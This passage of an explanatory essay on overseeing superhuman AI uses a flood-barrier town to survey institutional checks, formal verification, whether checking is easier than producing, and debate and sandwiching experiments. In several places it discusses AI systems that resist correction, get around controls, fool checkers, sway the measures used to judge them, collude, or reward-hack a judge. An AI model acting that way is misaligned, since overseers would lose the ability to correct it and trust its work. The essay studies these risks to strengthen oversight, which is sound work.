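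- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In mixed cases people should decide by default, and the algorithm gets a role only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

The agency must also provide evidence that the people it has assigned to oversee the algorithm can do so. In the second stage, the public reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval.

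The town could leave calculating a wall's thickness to a well-tested system because it takes little discretion, unlike choosing which streets to protect. To find out whether its board adds any safety, the town could plant faults in 20 of 40 designs, give all 40 to similar boards, and publish how many sound and faulty designs they accept. If they accept 18 of each, the town learns before construction starts that it needs another safeguard.

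The people voting in the second stage may still not understand what they are approving, but they would be judging evidence about how well a system and its checks perform, which can be much easier to follow than the design. For example, a shopkeeper can understand that checks which caught 18 of 20 planted faults missed two. However, the trial can only include faults that somebody knows how to plant, so it provides little evidence about faults that no human engineer would recognise.

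### Institutions built on distrust

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Regular elections, for example, allow for the possibility that officials will turn out badly. Laux, who with Baum distinguished gates from switches, condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for the oversight of AI. He wants them to guard against overseers who lack competence and overseers who have the wrong incentives. In the town, they might work as follows:

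- Justification: the town explains publicly why it is using an AI designer, and shows that the people who will check the barrier are able to find faults in one.
- Periodic mandates: a different firm inspects the barrier every five years, so that no inspector depends on repeat business from the developer.
- Collective decisions: a panel decides whether the barrier has passed its tests. Several people are harder to corrupt than one, and they can correct each other's mistakes if they know different things, so the panel needs an engineer and a fisherman more than it needs another shopkeeper.
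- Limited competence, in the sense of limited powers: the board sets the flood standard and a separate inspectorate tests the design. Neither can take over the other's job.
- Justiciability and accountability: a family whose home floods can take its complaint to a tribunal, and an inspector who never opened the test results may have to pay damages.
- Transparency: the town publishes the results, the names of the people who checked them and the share of the checking that AI did, in a form that residents can follow.

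These principles can conflict. A new inspection firm has to learn how the barrier works, so rotation may make inspectors more independent but less competent. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives wherever they apply, but he is less sure about their effect on competence. The town needs both, because an honest, independent inspector who is liable for damages may still not know whether the foundations will hold.

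### Specifications and proofs

Formal verification, in which a program checks a proof, could make up for some of the competence that overseers lack. People approve a specification, a mathematical statement of what the barrier must do, and the AI system supplies a design and a proof that the design meets the specification. Nobody has to read the design or the proof, but somebody has to make sure that the builders follow the design.

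Suppose the board will accept up to 20 centimetres of water in the streets during any storm with a surge of up to five metres. The specification might then be

*L*(*d*, *s*) ≤ 0.2 for every storm *s* in *S*,

where *d* is the design, *S* is the set of all such storms and *L* is the greatest depth of water in the streets, in metres, according to an agreed model of the estuary. A simulation covers only the storms that somebody runs, whereas a proof covers every storm in the set. A correct checker also rejects a false proof however clever or dishonest the system that wrote it, so this kind of check does not weaken as the capability gap widens. Mathematicians already rely on such checkers.

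The guarantee covers only what the specification states, and it holds only if the model is accurate. This specification doesn't mention the harbour, so a barrier whose gates never open could satisfy it. If the model also leaves out the river, the proof will succeed even though the river would flood the town from behind. A river flowing at 50 cubic metres a second into a closed basin of two square kilometres raises the water level by about nine centimetres an hour, or more than two metres a day.

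People therefore still have to judge the specification. That is progress if the specification is ten pages long and the design is ten thousand. But a full specification would have to cover silt, rust, shipping, maintenance and the strength of every joint. It could run to hundreds of pages, and the town would probably need an AI system to draft it. The board would then be approving another document it did not understand. Some of the town's aims, such as not spoiling the view of the sea, may be impossible to express as a formula.

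A board can test a specification by asking an AI critic for the worst design that would satisfy it. If the critic proposed gates that never open, every member would see what the specification was missing. The method works only if the critic can find the worst designs and has a reason to report them.

### Knowing best and having the right to decide

If an AI system came to understand floods, and even the residents' own interests, better than the residents do, somebody might suggest that it set the goals too. The political scientist Robert Dahl called the idea that those who know best should govern "guardianship". As Tony Rost (2026) summarises in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Dahl objected that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than people can realistically have, and that no identifiable group has shown it is competent to rule. A superintelligent system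 might meet the knowledge requirement, so Rost thinks the case against guardianship would then have to rest on something else.

The philosopher David Estlund makes such an argument against what he calls the "expert/boss fallacy", which is to infer from somebody's superior knowledge that they have a right to rule. A doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to lock his fridge. Even if the AI system could predict which flood standard the town would be happiest with in twenty years, somebody would still have to authorise it to choose.

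Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, make a similar point about systems already in use. They argue that being accurate, expert, efficient or fair does not entitle anyone to make a decision, and that the question of entitlement comes first. Automation often gives power to outsiders without any legitimate process. For example, American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over who stays in jail before trial. Similarly, the company that developed the town's AI system may have decided how the system weighs a flooded cellar against a blocked harbour.

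Public acceptance does not settle the matter either. Stone and Mittelstadt note that the public regarded Volkswagen and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct was exposed, and that people are slow to question institutions they deal with every day. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic that democratic authorisation can make automated decisions legitimate. This supports giving the residents the final say over the town's charter, though that right is of little use if they cannot exercise it.

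### A governor that nobody can follow

Rost doubts that they could. He argues that theories of government presuppose "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Theorists have not had to state this assumption because it has always held.

To test it, Rost imagines an AI system, far more capable than any human institution, that holds a limited public office, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. A constitution defines its powers, and people can suspend or dissolve the office and must renew it periodically. He also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. For the town, this might be a system that runs all the estuary's flood defences under a charter. Rost judges the arrangement on six dimensions and considers it inadequate if it fails on any one of them.

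| Dimension | What it requires | The problem | Where a remedy might come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Its reasoning is beyond them | New theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces consequences | Overseers cannot evaluate the explanation | Technical progress, at least in part |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It may be able to resist | Technical progress |
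| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | It could get around their controls | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Its success invites a wider mandate | Institutional design |
| Institutional resilience | Everything else keeps working if it fails | Too much depends on one system | Institutional design |

Rost calls the problems with legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, because they would remain however well developers built the system. He thinks better design could deal with the last two. The danger for subsidiarity is that the system's mandate grows. The town might hand over control of the drains because the barrier works so well, then the roads during a storm, then planning permission because new houses affect the drains. Courts could enforce the limits of the mandate, and independent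 reviewers could settle where those limits lie. To improve resilience, several AI systems could check each other instead of one system doing everything.

The other two structural problems, legitimacy and non-domination, call for new theory. Rost takes from John Rawls the view that legitimacy requires those in power to justify themselves with reasons that citizens can assess. A 200-page court judgment meets this requirement because a patient enough reader could follow it. If an AI system's reasoning is hard to follow only because researchers lack the tools to read it, better tools would help. But if the reasoning is beyond human understanding, people could not assess it as a justification even with full access to it.

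Non-domination is Pettit's idea that people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if they never use it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that has too much power. Rost argues that there is no institution to reform when the power comes from the difference in ability itself.

He also expects that if nobody can judge the system independently, safeguards that now work separately will fail together. Citizens will be unable to understand the system's reasons, overseers will be unable to evaluate its performance, and people who object will be unable to contest its decisions.

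### Central banks and courts

Rost compares this with central banks, to which elected politicians delegate decisions about interest rates. A central bank publishes its minutes, its leaders testify before legislators, and politicians choose their successors. Even if the bank is secretive, its leaders still have to answer questions, because each check works without the others. He thinks these checks work because legislators, helped by staff economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves.

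Legislators can judge the bank without reproducing its forecasts, because they can compare inflation with a published target. If the figures come out monthly, a five-year term gives them 60 readings. But a once-in-fifty-years storm has only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of hitting the barrier in that time, and a board that employed a human engineer would have the same difficulty. How soon and how often results appear therefore matters as well as the gap in ability. Rost replies that a very capable system could influence the measures by which people judge it, and that people might be unable to tell which results it had caused. To reduce the first risk, the town would at least want someone independent of the system to run the tide gauges.

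Comparability was not enough in one court case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing if they were warned about its limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could have understood, but its developer kept the details a trade secret. Green finds the ruling contradictory because the court wanted judges to use the scores without letting the scores change any decisions. Rost accepts that secrecy caused the trouble in this case, not superhuman reasoning.

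Courts can also oversee work they could not do themselves. A judge who knows no hydraulics can tell whether an AI system closed a harbour in a month when its charter forbade closure. It is harder for her to judge the system's decision if the charter allows closure in emergencies and only the system can tell how serious the emergency was.

Rost's argument has another weakness. He calls a gap in ability radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the safeguards working, so the failure of safeguards under a radical gap follows from his definition. He considers a related objection, that an incomprehensible governor is bound to fail standards that require comprehension, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but an incomprehensible governor would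 still fail the test of legitimacy by definition. It remains an empirical question which AI systems will exceed their overseers' ability to evaluate them, and in what kinds of work.

The best reply to Rost is that the town can hire the AI system as a contractor, under rules people wrote and for reasons they understand, without making it a governor. Residents then need to be able to contest a breach of those rules, but they don't need to follow the reasoning behind every detail of the work. Few citizens could assess the safety of a nuclear reactor, so they rely on institutions whose experts can. Comparability may therefore matter more between institutions than between individuals, and rival AI systems could help human institutions keep up, provided the systems don't collude or share blind spots.

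This reply works best where people can see results before any damage becomes irreversible, and Rost himself suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge outcomes. The town's charter could let an AI system decide when to close the gates, because about 700 high tides a year would show how well it predicts the water level. The charter could also require foundations of a type that human engineers know how to assess, even if they cost more than the ones the system would have chosen.

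## Is checking easier than producing?

A town that hires an AI system to design a barrier still needs somebody who can tell whether the design is good. How hard that is depends partly on how much easier it is to check a barrier than to design one. In a talk titled *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike generalizes the assumption behind recursive reward modelling into the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a language model that writes an entire code base. People are poor at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can decide whether it is real with much less effort than it would take to find it.

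The principle can mean at least three different things:

- Solving a problem takes more effort than checking a proposed solution.
- Making something with a certain property takes more effort than finding out whether a given thing has it.
- Finding a fault takes more effort than confirming it once somebody has pointed it out.

Leike's example supports the claim about faults. A board that wants to know whether a barrier is sound must rely on the claim about properties, which is harder to defend.

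### Problems with quick checks

The formal model for the claim about solutions is NP, which also appears in the theory of debate. A problem is in NP if there is a polynomial *p* and a polynomial-time checker *V* such that, for every input *x*, the answer is "yes" if and only if

*V*(*x*, *w*) accepts for some *w* of length at most *p*(|*x*|).

Here *w* is the evidence and |*x*| is the length of the input. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

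Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long some of these problems take to solve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the scientists who proposed the hypothesis are among the experts examining the result. Even if the disproof is correct, P and NP may still differ.

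Under the definition of NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have evidence. If the question is whether any storm can make a barrier fail, one such storm is enough to show that the answer is "yes", but a "no" means that the barrier withstands every storm, which no single storm can show.

### Freivalds's test

Short randomised tests, like those in Zhang and colleagues' example of multiplying two tables of numbers, can make checking take very little computation. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised one such test in the 1970s. Suppose an AI system claims that *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* tables, *A* and *B*. Calculating the product the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. To check the claim, a person picks a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones, works out *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and compares them, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications.

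For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports a matrix *C* with 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (0, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check exposes the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the check misses the error. The check exposes the error for two of the four possible values of *r*.

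A correct product always passes. If *C* is wrong, *AB* − *C* contains at least one nonzero number. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one of the two choices for the entry that multiplies this number can make its row sum to zero. A wrong product therefore passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and *k* independent checks with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For two tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes a billion multiplications. Twenty checks take about 60 million, or 6 per cent as many, and miss an error less than once in a million times.

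If only one of the million entries in *C* is wrong, recalculating one entry at random has a one in a million chance of finding it. Freivalds's test does better because each check combines all the entries, so an error in any of them can affect the result. Nobody has a similar way to check all the parts of a flood barrier at once.

### Problems without a formal statement

John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people generalize too much from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are, by definition, easy to check. NP therefore can't show that checking is easier than solving for problems in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

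One reply compares this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. An overseer who gets such a pile can ask for a taller one, just as she can reject any program that does not obviously stop. Another reply points out that in complexity theory, checking means checking evidence, and Wentworth's programmer has not supplied any. If the overseer demands a proof and rejects every proof that is too hard to follow, her task stays easy.

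The town could use this approach by refusing any barrier whose soundness the system could not demonstrate to an engineer. It might then reject the best design, and it could still accept one that looked simple but had a hidden fault. Wentworth expects a system whose goal is to get its work approved to look for designs that fool the checker.

Many practical questions also have no formal statement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers buying a fridge. He cannot write down a test that only the best fridge for him, by his own long-term values, would pass, because he does not understand those values well enough. If an AI system gave him a proof that a certain fridge was best, he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about him. One reader objected that this has little to do with NP, since choosing a fridge is not a mathematical problem. That makes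 the difficulty worse, because more computing power would not help.

The same object can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth gives the example of buying code from a contractor. He can try the code out, but establishing that it has no security holes is much harder.

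### What buyers can see

Wentworth thinks hidden flaws are normal in everyday life. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or sink, he would find flaws he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have no reason to fix such flaws. He expects the same problem when people hire AI systems to do safety research. He believes Paul Christiano considers checking generally easy, and he sees this as their main disagreement.

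Several readers thought this misrepresented Christiano. One pointed out that Christiano considers hiring hard because it is difficult to tell whether somebody is good at a job. Others noted that checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. A buyer can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. She may miss other flaws, but she is still better off than if she had to make her own.

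Wentworth answers that safety can depend on a single property. If people need to know whether an AI system is deceiving them and cannot find out, being able to check everything else does not solve the problem.

People who think checking is easier than producing also cite fraud, which investigators often uncover with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replies that this is only because nobody expects investigators to catch all of it. Similarly, few people would agree to review scientific papers if they faced execution for missing an error. One defender of the original view responded that few people would write papers on those terms either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful. That seems right for large volumes of routine work, but not for a single flood barrier, where one missed flaw could be disastrous.

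The strongest argument that checking is easier than producing concerns faults that somebody has already found. An attacker can hide a weakness in one place while a defender has to search everywhere, but once another AI system has found the weakness, a person can usually confirm it. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI system that found an error in a 2020 paper about releasing data while protecting the privacy of the people in it. A counterexample with only three items refuted the claimed result.

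Wentworth objects that people would mostly not notice any faults they couldn't recognise even when shown them, so the lack of examples proves little. His opponent suggests looking for cases that take ten or a hundred hours, or a lot of expertise, to confirm. In software, someone who cannot follow an argument that a program is insecure can still watch somebody break into it. The opponent had also looked at some winning entries in a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it.

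Both sides could be right about the work they have in mind. But even a stable advantage for checking would not protect an overseer from a growing capability gap. Suppose checking always takes a tenth of the effort of producing. An engineer could check work that would have taken her 100 hours to produce in 10 hours, but if a system did work that would have taken her 10,000 hours, checking it would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

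### Models marking their own solutions

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how well AI models solve and check difficult mathematics. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the leading models, to write step-by-step solutions to 80 competition problems. They kept 200 solutions, and human graders marked all 1,860 steps. A step counted as correct only if it was true, properly justified and independent of any earlier mistake. Even with the official solutions, the graders took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step.

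The graders accepted 58 per cent of the steps. When the models marked their own solutions, they consistently agreed with the graders on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks.

This comparison sets a low bar, though. A model that marked every step as correct would agree with the graders on exactly the steps it had got right, so its checking score would equal its solving score. Catching a few errors could raise its checking score above that. The weaker models in the study accepted nearly every step. The published scores imply that one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted about 98 per cent of correct steps and about 90 per cent of wrong ones. It still agreed with the graders on about 61 per cent of all steps, more than the 58 per cent that were correct.

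The results for whole solutions are better evidence that checking is easier than producing. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, but its scores imply that, across all three models' work, it accepted about 98 per cent of correct solutions and rejected about 59 per cent of flawed ones. However, all three models caught errors more easily in Sonnet's solutions than in the stronger models', and Sonnet did badly at finding the stronger models' errors. Its advantage as a checker was therefore smallest on the work of more capable models, which is what an overseer would have to judge when the AI is more capable than they are.

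Models that were better at solving also tended to be better at checking. Longer reasoning improved the checks, but taking a majority vote of up to 16 hurried judgements from one model hardly helped. If the same is true of people, the town would do better to give one competent engineer a month than 16 an afternoon each.

Research problems can be harder to check than competition problems. In the First Proof test, AI systems confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but according to The Sociable, only two held up when experts reviewed them. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians who ran the test, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round taught the organizers how difficult checking can be. Some errors were ones that nobody who understood the terms would make, so experience with human mistakes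 was of limited use.

### When the answer key is wrong

Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no time, but somebody has to write the key. Expert mathematicians supplied the answers for the FrontierMath benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, published by Epoch AI in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, had a similar problem. Human developers had screened the tasks, and automatic tests decide whether a model has repaired the software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 per cent of those tasks, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16 per cent of the whole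 benchmark.

An audit that starts with failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, because when a test is too lenient, bad work passes and there is no failure to investigate. For a flood barrier, an overly lenient test would be more dangerous than an overly strict one. The town might require every design to pass a load test and learn years later that the test was based on the wrong kind of soil.

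### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of computing each, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal verification.

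OpenAI also provided Lean proofs with an earlier batch of results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a mathematician who wants to know whether the computer checked the right claims can read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. But Lean cannot check whether a result is new or interesting.

Somebody has to follow the argument to check the unformalised results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publishing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reported that the company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and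 citations. These 17 papers are about 2 per cent of the total, but that is little evidence of the overall error rate because nobody could have read all 722 so quickly.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. In the same article, the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. He presumably had the expertise to judge a clear proof, so the way the paper was written added to the capability gap.

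Formalisation can also go wrong when the computer-checked proof differs from the human-readable one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the computer has not checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

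OpenAI has not released its claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before publishing it. Even if checking the proof is far easier than discovering it, checking could take experts a very long time.

### Research that a computer cannot mark

Machine learning research rarely comes with a machine-checkable proof like those written in Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers for the NeurIPS conference. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

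The authors could see that the work fell short, which is encouraging for human review, but they had already studied the same questions themselves, and the town board has not. Two cases are also too few to show how often experts can recognise bad AI research. Because the authors rejected everything, the cases don't show whether experts would recognise good AI research either.

The volume of work is another obstacle. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, find that AI does best on structured tasks with external checks, and that it produces plausible research faster than anyone can verify it. For example, code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. One system they describe wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. If a careful review takes six hours, eight reviewers working eight hours a day would barely keep up, even though reviewing a paper takes much less effort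 than writing one normally does.

### What makes work checkable

Work is easier to check when it has several of these features:

- The overseer can state exactly what counts as success before seeing the work. A minimum wall thickness meets this condition, but "a barrier that suits the town" does not.
- Each serious fault has a short demonstration that the overseer can follow, like the three-item counterexample.
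- Somebody can calculate how likely a check is to miss a fault, whoever did the work. Freivalds's test and the interactive proofs behind debate have this feature, but an engineer's general impression does not.
- Results arrive quickly and failures do little harm. The town can try out new software for predicting tides for a month before it controls any gates.

The foundations have few of these features, but a charter that requires a familiar type of foundation would give them more. An engineer can also ask for borehole samples at every pier, so that a critic who claims the clay is too deep can point to a measurement.

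### What evidence would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the claim about faults by measuring how long people take to do a task, to find faults in someone else's work, and to confirm faults others have pointed out. They would need to repeat this as the capability gap between the people and the AI system grew. The case for AI critics would be much stronger if confirming a fault stayed quick, but Wentworth's pessimism would be justified if more and more real faults took weeks to confirm. Software is a good place to start because people can demonstrate a security hole by exploiting it.

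Such tests cannot measure how common faults are that nobody finds. To estimate that, researchers would have to audit approved work using a slower and more reliable method. If they audited 60 randomly chosen approved designs and found no serious faults, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in twenty of the approved designs had a serious fault the audit could detect. They would still learn nothing about faults that the audit could not detect, such as the undetectable tampering in the vault example.

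OpenAI's manuscripts would allow such an audit. The company plans to add more Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Before it does, mathematicians could record their verdicts on the unformalised papers and how long each took. Later formalisation would show how often they were right, provided somebody checked that the Lean proofs matched the papers. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would give a better idea of how hard the solutions were to produce.

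Good results in mathematics might not carry over to flood barriers, because a barrier's specifications may leave something out. To measure that risk, engineers would have to follow approved barriers through years of storms and compare their performance with the reviewers' predictions.

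## Do assisted judges reach the right verdict?

Even if checking a barrier is easier than designing one, it may still be too hard for a board of laypeople with AI help. Researchers measure the effect of AI help by giving judges questions that the researchers can answer reliably but the judges cannot on their own, then comparing how often the judges are right with and without help.

### How the experiments work

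Many of these experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parties: a non-expert, an AI system that can do the task but may not share people's aims, and an expert who provides the reference answer. The non-expert works with the system and succeeds if she reaches the expert's answer without the expert's help. To test the town board, an engineer would first determine which of 40 barriers were sound, then leave the room while the board questioned the AI system about them.

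The system has to have some advantage over the judge. Researchers create it in several ways, which stand in for different problems:

- They hide a text. The debaters can read a story, but the judge sees only what they quote from it. This stands in for a board that has no access to a document, or no time to read it.
- They use a weaker AI model as the judge. Both sides see the whole problem, but the judge is less able to solve it. Researchers can collect thousands of verdicts this way, though a model's mistakes may differ from a person's.
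- They ask laypeople about a specialist field. This stands in for an expertise gap.

A judge lacks information if she could decide once given the relevant documents, and lacks ability if she has them all and still cannot decide. A board member lacks ability, for example, if he has the borehole records but cannot tell what they mean for the foundations. An assistant that only finds documents will not help him.

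The results also depend on what researchers compare debate with. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. In many studies, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees is exactly as accurate as the system, which can be hard to beat.

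### Early results

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. They did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. This was encouraging because a chat is about the simplest kind of help.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and came to doubt that the participants had evaluated the assistant's arguments. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise went along with the assistant.

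Answering the questions you know and deferring to the assistant on the rest can work very well. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which makes her right 47.5 per cent of the time. The assistant is right 70 per cent of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she follows this rule, she is right 79 per cent of the time. This is better than either of them does alone, although she hasn't judged any arguments. The advantage shrinks as the assistant learns the things that only she knew.

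Other researchers tested debate by hiding a text from the judge. The first such experiments used short debates and found no significant benefit. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debates between people helped judges more than consultancy did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage weakens once the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding the right passage, which makes up for a judge's missing information but not for a lack of ability.

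Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak language models judge stronger ones in mathematics, programming and logic. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, judging a debate did not make them consistently more accurate than answering the question directly.

Burns and colleagues studied a different kind of oversight, called weak-to-strong training. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that this could bring out abilities the weaker models lacked. This method doesn't need a judge to reach a correct verdict, because a strong model that already has the relevant knowledge can avoid some of the weaker model's mistakes. But if those mistakes follow a pattern, the strong model may copy them, like the human simulator in the vault example.

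### What a critic adds

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. A strong model writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic then chooses whether to agree with the solution, so neither side has to defend an answer it rejects. The two argue before a weaker judge who can see both the problem and the solution. The study compares this setup with open consultancy.

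The researchers score the judges by macro-F1, which penalises rubber-stamping because it gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A board that approves all 100 barriers when only 80 are sound is right 80 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 44 per cent because it never identifies a faulty one.

They tested five pairs of models. They also reviewed transcripts that ended in correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of relying on the speakers' claims.

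| Task | Debater / judge | Solved alone | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, without / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
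| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

Only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the gain for the large Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In these three pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed.

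Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when shown only the solution. The judge must also check the claims in the critic's speech rather than summarise it as testimony. Neither condition held in the two pairs with no gain, so the experiment cannot show whether failing just one would remove the benefit. Because the experiment covered only five pairs, they regard this explanation as a well-supported hypothesis.

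In all five pairs, the debater was better at marking solutions than at writing them, yet two of the judges gained nothing. The board doesn't benefit from checking being easier than producing if the board and its critic are equally good at checking.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later replies, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. On the programming problems, judges still did worse with a second consultant in place of the critic than they did with debate. This suggests the town should pay for one independent critique and skip the argument that follows.

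However, nobody had trained these critics to mislead. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so the town could have done about as well by adopting the critic's opinion. The town needs a judge, and perhaps the later replies, mainly to guard against a dishonest critic, which the experiment did not test.

### When the critic trains to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained their critics to win. One model learned both to write solutions to competition mathematics problems and to criticise them. A weaker model, which was not trained during the experiment, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it.

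When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, the judge accepted more and more of its solutions while fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it for matching the true answers. Debate with a critic thus closed 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak, since developers who lack the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

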